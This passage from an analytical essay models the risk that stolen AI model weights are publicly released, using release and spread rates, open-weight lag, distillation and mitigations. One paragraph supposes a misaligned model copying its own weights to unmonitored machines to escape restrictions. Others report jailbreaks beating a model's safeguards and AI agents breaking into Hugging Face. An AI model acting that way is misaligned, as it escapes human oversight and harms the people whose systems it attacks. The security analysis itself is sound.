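Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. It reportedly stayed away from hacking tasks to avoid being noticed. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

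Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign of the activity going beyond the contractor's environment. Nobody has reported that the group obtained any weights, so it was not a holder, and the incident was neither a leak nor a public release. Anthropic could end the access by cancelling credentials. If the group had taken a copy of the weights from the contractor's own servers, cancelling credentials would not have stopped the group from using them.

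*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, who thought the breach was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access, and each additional person made a breach more likely. His reasoning matches the series model, but the incident is a poor example of it. The unauthorized users got in through a contractor that tests models for Anthropic, and they might have done so even if no outside company had received the preview.

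Giving many people access also doesn't make a breach nearly certain within two weeks. At the highest of the three rates that Grimes estimated for conspiracies, 3,000 people would have about a 3 percent chance of exposing a secret in that time. Sharing a login with friends is a smaller step than exposing a scandal, so the real rate was presumably higher, though nobody knows by how much. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but that is a guess based on how easily a few forum members got in. A borrowed login would let a state use the model but wouldn't give it the weights.

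Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link". He is right about where it failed, but dozens of organisations and an unknown number of contractors could have been the weakest link, and an investigator could not have identified it with confidence before the failure.

### Weights compared with exploits and nuclear material

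Some properties of weights make them easier to keep secret than an exploit, and others make them easier to share. The table compares the three kinds of secret, and its last two columns give the likely effect on a holder of weights compared with a holder of an exploit.

| Property | Model weights | Exploit | Nuclear material | Effect on release rate | Effect on spread rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
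| Size | Terabytes | Usually small enough to email | About 25 kg of highly enriched uranium for a bomb | Lowers it slightly | Lowers it for theft, hardly for gifts |
| Equipment needed | Servers with many AI chips | An ordinary computer | A weapon design and a skilled workshop | Unclear | Raises it at first, then lowers it |
| Does use expose it? | Hardly | Often | Use destroys it | Lowers it | Raises it |
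| Can a defender patch it away? | No | Usually | No | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Can anyone trace a copy? | To the developer, yes. To the holder, only if copies carry marks | Sometimes, from the code | Often to a type of source, from its composition | Lowers it for states | Lowers it if copies carry marks |

The size of the weights matters mostly when someone steals them over a network. For example, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to send at a billion bits per second, but about six months if the holder limits all outgoing traffic to a million bits per second. RAND's level 4 includes hardware that enforces such a limit, though RAND's experts disagreed about whether a limit could work without severely harming legitimate use. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression weakens this protection by making copies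 easier to move.

The size of the weights does little to stop a holder who wants to share them. Two terabytes fit on one portable disk, which an officer can hand to a contractor. A member of the public with an ordinary connection may need only a day or two to download the files.

The need for chips raises the spread rate right after the theft and lowers it later. An intelligence agency can use an exploit alone, but if it lacks the chips to run a model, it has to give the weights to someone who has enough. Later in the chain, a small criminal group that can't run the model has less reason to buy it. The effect on the release rate is unclear, because such a group may still want to trade the files, and a holder that can neither use nor sell its copy has little to lose by posting it.

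The cost of running a stolen model is a weaker barrier than the cost of owning the chips. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's estimate, generating 100,000 words would cost about 67 cents. Anyone able to rent suitable servers could use a public copy.

Using a model exposes much less than using an exploit, which the attacker has to send to the target. The weights stay on the holder's own machines, and the target sees only what the model wrote. In the example of a criminal group that attacked 10,000 phones, use alone created a 63 percent yearly chance of exposing the exploit. If the group had attacked the same phones with help from a stolen model, the yearly chance of exposing the weights through use would be close to zero.

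Using the model still adds some risk, because a working copy has to be on running servers where employees can reach it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. A copy on a disk in a safe is better protected, so a holder that stops using the model and locks its copy away would lower its release rate.

Stolen weights probably spread faster than exploits because using them carries less risk of making them public, so a state has less reason to refuse a request for them. An ally that could use the lender's copy may still ask for its own if it doesn't want the lender to see its questions.

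When a software company fixes the flaw an exploit relies on, the exploit gradually loses most of its value. RAND gives the example of the SamSam ransomware, whose operators were still attacking computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. A developer cannot update a stolen copy of a model, so defenders can only reduce what a thief gains from particular uses. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Mozilla used early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. If a thief later stole Mythos, they could not use those flaws against anyone who had updated Firefox, but they could still use the model for anything else.

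Stolen weights therefore keep their value until better models are easily available. Since no fix will suddenly reduce that value, holders have reason to guard their copies for longer, which lowers the release rate. But buyers will also stay interested for longer, which raises the spread rate.

The developer can recognise a stolen copy of its model if it can query the copy. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If a suspicious model then appears on the internet, or a foreign company starts to sell access to one, the developer can enter the phrase and check for that response. The phrase does not help while the thief uses the model in private.

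A secret phrase identifies the model but not the holder that released it, because all copies respond to it in the same way. Identifying the holder requires a different mark in each copy. Mistral may have traced Miqu to its source this way, though Mensch did not say so. Such marks also lower both rates by giving recipients a reason to be careful. They can mislead when a model leaks several times in a row. If a thief took a cloud provider's copy and a proxy group published it two years and three holders later, the mark would still identify the cloud provider.

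Holders of weights may be less likely than holders of exploits to release their copies but more likely to share them, and these differences have opposite effects on the risk of public release. Suppose holders of an exploit have a release rate of 0.10 a year and a spread rate of 0.25. Under the formula for a growing group of holders, the chance of public release within five years is 58 percent. If holders of weights have a release rate of only 0.03, a spread rate of 0.67 gives the same 58 percent chance. All four rates are invented, and the real rates for weights could make the risk higher or lower than for exploits. A lower release rate is therefore not enough to show that weights are safer.

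### Would a thief publish the weights?

In a short post on why someone might steal weights, which he describes as hastily written, Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish them. The state's diplomatic relations would suffer if the world knew it had stolen a frontier model, and the developer could easily prove whose model it was. The laboratories would also tighten their security in response, so the state might not get another chance to steal weights. The same reasons count against selling access openly, which would not be profitable anyway.

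The reasons to keep stolen weights private are strongest for the most valuable models. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that was behind could use it in private to overtake its rivals, but would lose that advantage by publishing the weights. A thief has much less to gain from keeping an old model private if the developer already sells it to everyone.

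He is less sure about sales. Other states might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts that the weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a few months behind, if the buyer can't make money by offering access, and if the files reveal few of the techniques behind them. A low price would give a state less reason to sell, which would lower the spread rate.

A state might publish stolen weights to sabotage a rival. A country with too few chips to benefit much from a stolen model might prefer to destroy its rival's lead, since the rival's company could no longer charge a high price for something others could run themselves. The diplomatic damage would be smaller if nobody could prove who was responsible. US prosecutors say that Russian military intelligence officers published stolen Democratic Party emails in 2016 under the invented name Guccifer 2.0, and nobody has publicly established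 who the Shadow Brokers were. Unlike leaked emails, though, published weights would also arm the state's own enemies. Sabotage by a state therefore seems possible but unlikely as long as the model is useful for attacks.

Banerjee thinks activists who believe in open access might publish a model, but he doubts that people with limited skills could break into a leading laboratory. He makes an exception for a world where attacking becomes far easier than defending, though he says states would worry him more even then. His argument is reasonable for the original theft, but it doesn't cover an activist who already works for a later holder.

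A thief who wants money will usually sell the weights, because publishing them reduces their price to zero. Extortionists are the exception, because they sometimes have to publish what they stole to keep their threats credible. Ransomware gangs, for example, often steal a company's files and threaten to post them unless it pays. In March 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ posted source code it had stolen from Microsoft, a breach that RAND cites. A gang with a frontier model's weights could make the same demand of the developer, which would have more to lose than almost any other victim.

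An employee with a grievance shares none of the state's reasons for keeping the weights secret. Prosecutors said Joshua Schulte gave CIA files to WikiLeaks in revenge after disputes at work. As more organizations hold the weights, the number of such employees is likely to grow, and those at a contractor or proxy group may be less loyal than career intelligence officers.

The one known motive behind a public release of weights is enthusiasm, which fits none of these descriptions. Mensch called the customer's employee who posted Mistral's model over-enthusiastic. People who work with a remarkable model want to show it to their friends, and the forum members who used Mythos seem to have been mainly curious about it. An estimate of the release rate that counted only hostile or greedy holders would leave such people out.

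Banerjee also mentions that the thief could be the model itself. A model that did not share its developer's aims might copy its own weights to unmonitored computers so that it could operate without restrictions. If it controlled that copy, it would be a holder under the same definition as everyone else, but the history of nuclear material and exploits does not help to estimate its release rate.

The state's reasons for secrecy can also disappear suddenly. If the developer discovers the theft, closes the route the thief used and publicly accuses the state with convincing evidence, the state has already suffered much of the diplomatic damage and has probably lost its chance of a second theft. It can still use the model privately, but that is less valuable if the developer responds by releasing a better one, as Banerjee expects it would if a thief sold access. A state's release rate could therefore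 stay near zero for three years and be much higher in the fourth.

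## The chance of release while the model still matters

The *time window* is the period in which a public release would still matter. It closes when equal capability becomes freely available by another route, usually because a developer publishes an open-weight model as good as the stolen one. If a state's security fails in the fourth year, the window may already have closed.

### How far open-weight models trail

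*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the publication of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well on the same index. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched. Four other prominent open-weight models were 71, 95, 130 and 175 days behind.

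The gap then widens by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337, so anyone who had stolen it at launch would have had a model that no open-weight model yet matched.

*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a different index and puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a longer gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the widest range, 6 to 18 months.

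For stolen weights, a model's hacking ability matters more than its average ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and a model released nearly seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on hacking and six overall. Its successor, GLM-5.3, showed the opposite pattern in Epoch AI's estimates, trailing by six to seven months on hacking, compared with the four-month average for all abilities. It seems uncertain whether open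 models lag more or less on hacking than on other abilities, but the hacking estimates for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 all fall between four and seven months.

For other abilities, a stolen model may stay ahead of public ones for almost no time. Zhang reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology relevant to weapons.

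The window also depends on when the theft happens. The lag runs from the proprietary model's launch, but a laboratory may finish a model months earlier, and a thief who copies it then has longer. If the lag is six months and the theft happens three months after launch, only three months are left. For a model stolen around its launch, six months seems a reasonable central estimate, with a range from two months, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro, to 18 months, the top of Interconnects' range.

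### Distillation

The gap is short partly because of distillation, in which a "student" model is trained to imitate another model's answers. The student can gain much of the other model's ability without the student's developer repeating the research that created it.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and say distillation is the core of the firms' strategy. According to the agencies, the firms get around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. The agencies say this made development much faster and cheaper.

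Some details of the advisory can't be right. The agencies say DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list as its sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch AI dates to August and September 2025. Other evidence supports the general accusation. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, Anthropic found that three of the firms had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security adds that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign transfers, so nobody can say how long the window would be without distillation.

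The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If this works, open-weight models will fall further behind, and a stolen copy will stay valuable for longer. Preventing distillation is still worthwhile, but a laboratory that gets better at it has more to lose if its weights are stolen.

Distillation requires a model's answers, so a model that nobody outside the laboratory can query is safe from it until someone steals the weights. A holder of the stolen weights could then distil the model without limits and publish the student model as its own work. This would not be a public release by the strict definition, because the original weights would still be secret, but the public would have much of the same ability.

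### Capabilities that developers withhold

These comparisons measure lags only for capabilities that somebody eventually published. If a developer keeps a capability to itself and no open-weight developer ever matches it, the comparisons leave it out, and the window could last for many years.

So far, withholding a model seems to have delayed public access to similar capabilities by only months. About five months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight model could also build complete exploits on its own. In tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Z.ai had held the weights back for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good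 at hacking* (2026).

GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos, though. Epoch AI's estimated lag of six to seven months would put it at about the level of early 2026, probably just before Mythos appeared. Before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI warned that it could not predict from its own figures whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps it had seen in Mythos and GPT-5.5.

The gap could widen for other reasons. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes an area that closed laboratories could dominate, perhaps by training directly on feedback from their users. Governments could also forbid developers to publish their models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated banning open-weight models in summer 2026 and decided against it. Only a handful of companies publish models near the frontier, so a few decisions in Beijing or California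 could end the practice.

### An estimate for a theft that has happened

Suppose the theft in the invented chain happened on the day the model launched, and copies quickly reached the contractor but not yet the proxy group, so there are four holders.

The table adds a low and a high release rate for each holder to the middle rates from the earlier example. All the figures are illustrative. The agency's range is based on the rough count of public releases from state hacking arsenals, and the other ranges are judgements.

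| Holder | Low, per year | Middle, per year | High, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Agency | 0.1% | 3% | 4% |
| Company | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Contractor | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| All four, if independent | 3% | 31% | 55% |

The series formula gives the last row. With the middle rates, the chance that all four holders keep the secret for a year is 0.69. The chance that they keep it for half a year is the square root of that, or 0.83, so the chance of release within six months is 17 percent.

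These totals assume that the holders are independent and that nobody passes on another copy. Suppose instead that the company and the contractor use the same file-transfer software, that a break-in through it would expose both copies, and that this risk makes up half of the company's continuous rate. Counting the break-in once instead of twice lowers the combined continuous rate of 0.369 by 0.053.

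Now suppose the contractor creates one new holder every two years on average, and each, like the proxy group, has a 40 percent chance per year of releasing its copy but never passes it on. A holder that receives a copy late in the period has little time to release it, so the new holders add much less to the chance of release over six months than over five years.

| Assumption | Six months | One year | Five years |
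|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent holders | 17% | 31% | 84% |
| Company and contractor share a cause of failure | 15% | 27% | 79% |
| Shared cause, and the contractor creates new holders | 17% | 35% | 96% |

Over six months, the two corrections happen to cancel out. In general, a short window limits the damage from spread, the part of the problem that grows fastest.

Now apply the range of windows. The next table leaves out the two corrections, which are small compared with the gaps between its columns.

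| Window | Low rates | Middle rates | High rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5% | 6% | 13% |
| 6 months | 2% | 17% | 33% |
| 1 year | 3% | 31% | 55% |
| 18 months | 5% | 43% | 70% |
| 5 years | 15% | 84% | 98% |

Release is nearly certain only in the bottom right corner, where the window is about ten times as long as current lags and the holders are careless. With a six-month window and the middle rates, by far the most likely outcome is that the weights are still secret when the window closes.

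An estimate based on a single window leaves out the small chance of a very long one. If there is a 90 percent chance that the window is six months and a 10 percent chance that developers withhold the capability for five years, the chance of release within the window is 0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 84, or about 24 percent. About a third of that comes from the unlikely case. Estimates should therefore account for the chance that open-weight developers stop catching up, even if the average lag is well established.

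### The risk seen from today

The 17 percent applies only if somebody has stolen the weights. The risk before anyone knows whether there has been a theft is 17 percent times the chance of one. If there is a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) that a state steals a given model around its launch, the chance of a theft followed by a release within six months is 0.20 × 0.17, or 3.4 percent. The laboratory could also let its own copy out without any theft, which adds another 0.4 percentage points.

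The first figure would be 0.8 percent with a 5 percent chance of theft and 8 percent with a 50 percent chance. The security reviews that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 support the higher end, if a capable state is making a serious effort. But nobody outside the intelligence services knows how hard states are trying, and a state that can buy access or distil the model may not think theft is worth the trouble.

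This calculation assumes a single theft, but a spy inside a laboratory's network can take later models too. If the laboratory releases a better model every six months and the same four parties get each one, the chance that at least one of the year's two models becomes public within its own window is 1 − 0.83², or 31 percent. That is the same as the one-year risk for a single model with a one-year window. The short window therefore protects a laboratory much less if it has an undetected intruder than if it was robbed once.

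### Which changes lower the risk, and who could make them

Take the one-year figure of 31 percent and change one thing at a time.

| Change | One-year risk | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | |
| Cut the contractor's rate from 20% to 5% | 18% | The contractor, or a client that insists on it |
| Halve every holder's rate | 16% | All four holders |
| The contractor deletes its copy | 14% | The contractor, or a client that insists on it |
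| The agency never shares | 4% | The agency |
| Nobody steals the weights | 1% | The laboratory, and whoever helps it |

Getting the contractor to delete its copy reduces the risk slightly more than halving the rate at all four organisations. Cutting the contractor's rate to 5 percent is almost as effective as either, and involves inspecting one company. Both changes at the contractor work so well because it accounts for most of the risk.

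The laboratory and its government directly control only the last row. The contractor answers to the agency or the company, and both answer to a foreign state that presumably denies having the weights. Police can make the contractor's side business less attractive by arresting brokers and proxy members who travel abroad. American prosecutors caught the seller of Trenchant's exploits because he worked for an American contractor, but his Russian buyer was out of their reach. No one could check that the contractor had deleted its copy of the weights.

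The victim may have to hope that the thief guards its copy well. Once a foreign agency has the weights, its government and the victim's both want to keep them from the agency's own contractors. In the 1990s the United States paid for better security at nuclear sites in the former Soviet Union, under programmes that grew out of a 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Although the Soviet Union had aimed its nuclear weapons at America a few years earlier, it was still better for Russia to keep them than to lose them.

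The comparison has limits. Russia owned its uranium openly, so officials could discuss fences and inventories. Offering to help a thief protect stolen files would mean admitting the loss, revealing what the victim knows, and rewarding the theft. The help could also backfire if the state trusted its new security enough to share the weights more widely, like the managers in Sagan's argument who run a site in riskier ways once it has more guards. Security that keeps out criminals would also keep out the victim's own spies, who might be the only people able to find out who else has a copy.

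Other options take less effort. A government that learns a rival's contractor is selling access could warn the rival privately. It could also delay accusing the thief in public, since an accusation removes some of the thief's reasons for secrecy, though the delay would leave other laboratories unaware of the danger. RAND has already published good advice on protecting weights, which a foreign agency can read as easily as a laboratory can. These options are all uncomfortable, and a laboratory would surely do better to spend its effort on the last row of the table.

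Shortening the window from a year to six months lowers the risk from 31 to 17 percent, as much as halving every holder's rate. But the obvious way to shorten it is to publish an equally capable model sooner, which gives everyone the capability that secrecy was meant to keep from them. AISI treats the window as time for defenders who have the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar ones. A longer window therefore gives defenders more time but also makes a leak during it more harmful.

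### Which inputs move the answer

The next table starts from the 17 percent figure and changes one input at a time, leaving the others at their middle values.

| Input | Range tried | Chance of release within the window | Evidence for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the window | 2 to 18 months | 6% to 43% | Many measurements, which disagree |
| Contractor's yearly rate | 2% to 40% | 8% to 28% | None |
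| New holders the contractor creates per year | 0 to 2 | 17% to 26% | None |
| Company's yearly rate | 1% to 20% | 13% to 22% | None |
| Links between holders | Complete to none | 11% to 17% | None for weights |
| Laboratory's yearly rate | 0.1% to 3% | 16% to 18% | Little |
| Agency's yearly rate | 0.1% to 4% | 16% to 17% | Two releases in a guessed 200 agency-years |

Only the agency's release rate is based on a count, and it hardly affects the result, while the contractor's rate, which has no evidence to support it, changes the result by 20 percentage points. Better research on intelligence agencies would therefore improve this estimate little, but even a crude survey of how private contractors protect large stolen files would help a lot, if anyone could conduct one. The list of holders is just as uncertain. A fifth holder with a 40 percent release rate would raise the six-month chance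 of release from 17 to 36 percent, and the agency might not know that such a holder exists.

The window is the best-measured of the important inputs. A shorter window reduces the harm in two ways, by making a release less likely and by shortening the time for which a release gives the public something it could not otherwise get. With the middle rates and a six-month window, the model would be public for an average of 16 days before the window closed, counting cases with no release as zero days. With a one-year window, the average is 60 days, nearly four times as long, and the chance of a release nearly doubles.

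### What release adds when hostile parties already have the model

Once a rival state, its contractors and perhaps a criminal gang have a model, a public release may not add much harm. Zhang uses *marginal risk* to mean the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do. Zhang also notes that such comparisons need an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. Here the baseline includes everything the existing holders do with the weights and everything the public can do with open-weight models.

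A state's hackers are already among the most capable users the model will ever have, and they would gain nothing from a release. Many of the people who get the model that way would initially lack the servers to run it. According to Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year, but by then the stolen model would probably no longer matter.

A public release would also give defenders the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The argument for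 openness is even weaker for a stolen model. Defenders can already use the model if the developer sells access, and if not, the developer can give them access without giving attackers the weights. A release would mostly help people the developer would have refused or banned.

There are many such people. In a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each. A state that had such a model to itself would use the exploits against targets it cared about. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that a weaker model anyone can run privately is a more urgent danger than a brilliant one that few people can use. He points out that most of the criminal economy isn't "bottlenecked by any one task", so a model that helps a little with every step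 could change it more.

The record of hacking tools partly supports him. The NSA used EternalBlue quietly for years, and WannaCry followed within a month of the tool's publication. But Coruna did widespread damage without anyone publishing it, because criminals had a copy. The largest jump in harm may come when the weights first reach people who attack indiscriminately, and a later public release would then add less. This partly offsets the growth in risk along the chain. Each new holder makes a release more likely, but if that holder is a gang that sells its services, a release would add less harm because the gang is already causing some of it.

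That reasoning fails for uses that the existing holders would avoid. A state with a model that could help design a pathogen has to consider the risk to its own population and the threat of retaliation, and a gang that lives by extortion needs victims who can pay. A terrorist group may have none of these reasons for restraint. Even if five hostile holders had such a model for a year and none used it to design a pathogen, that would be little evidence of what a sixth might do.
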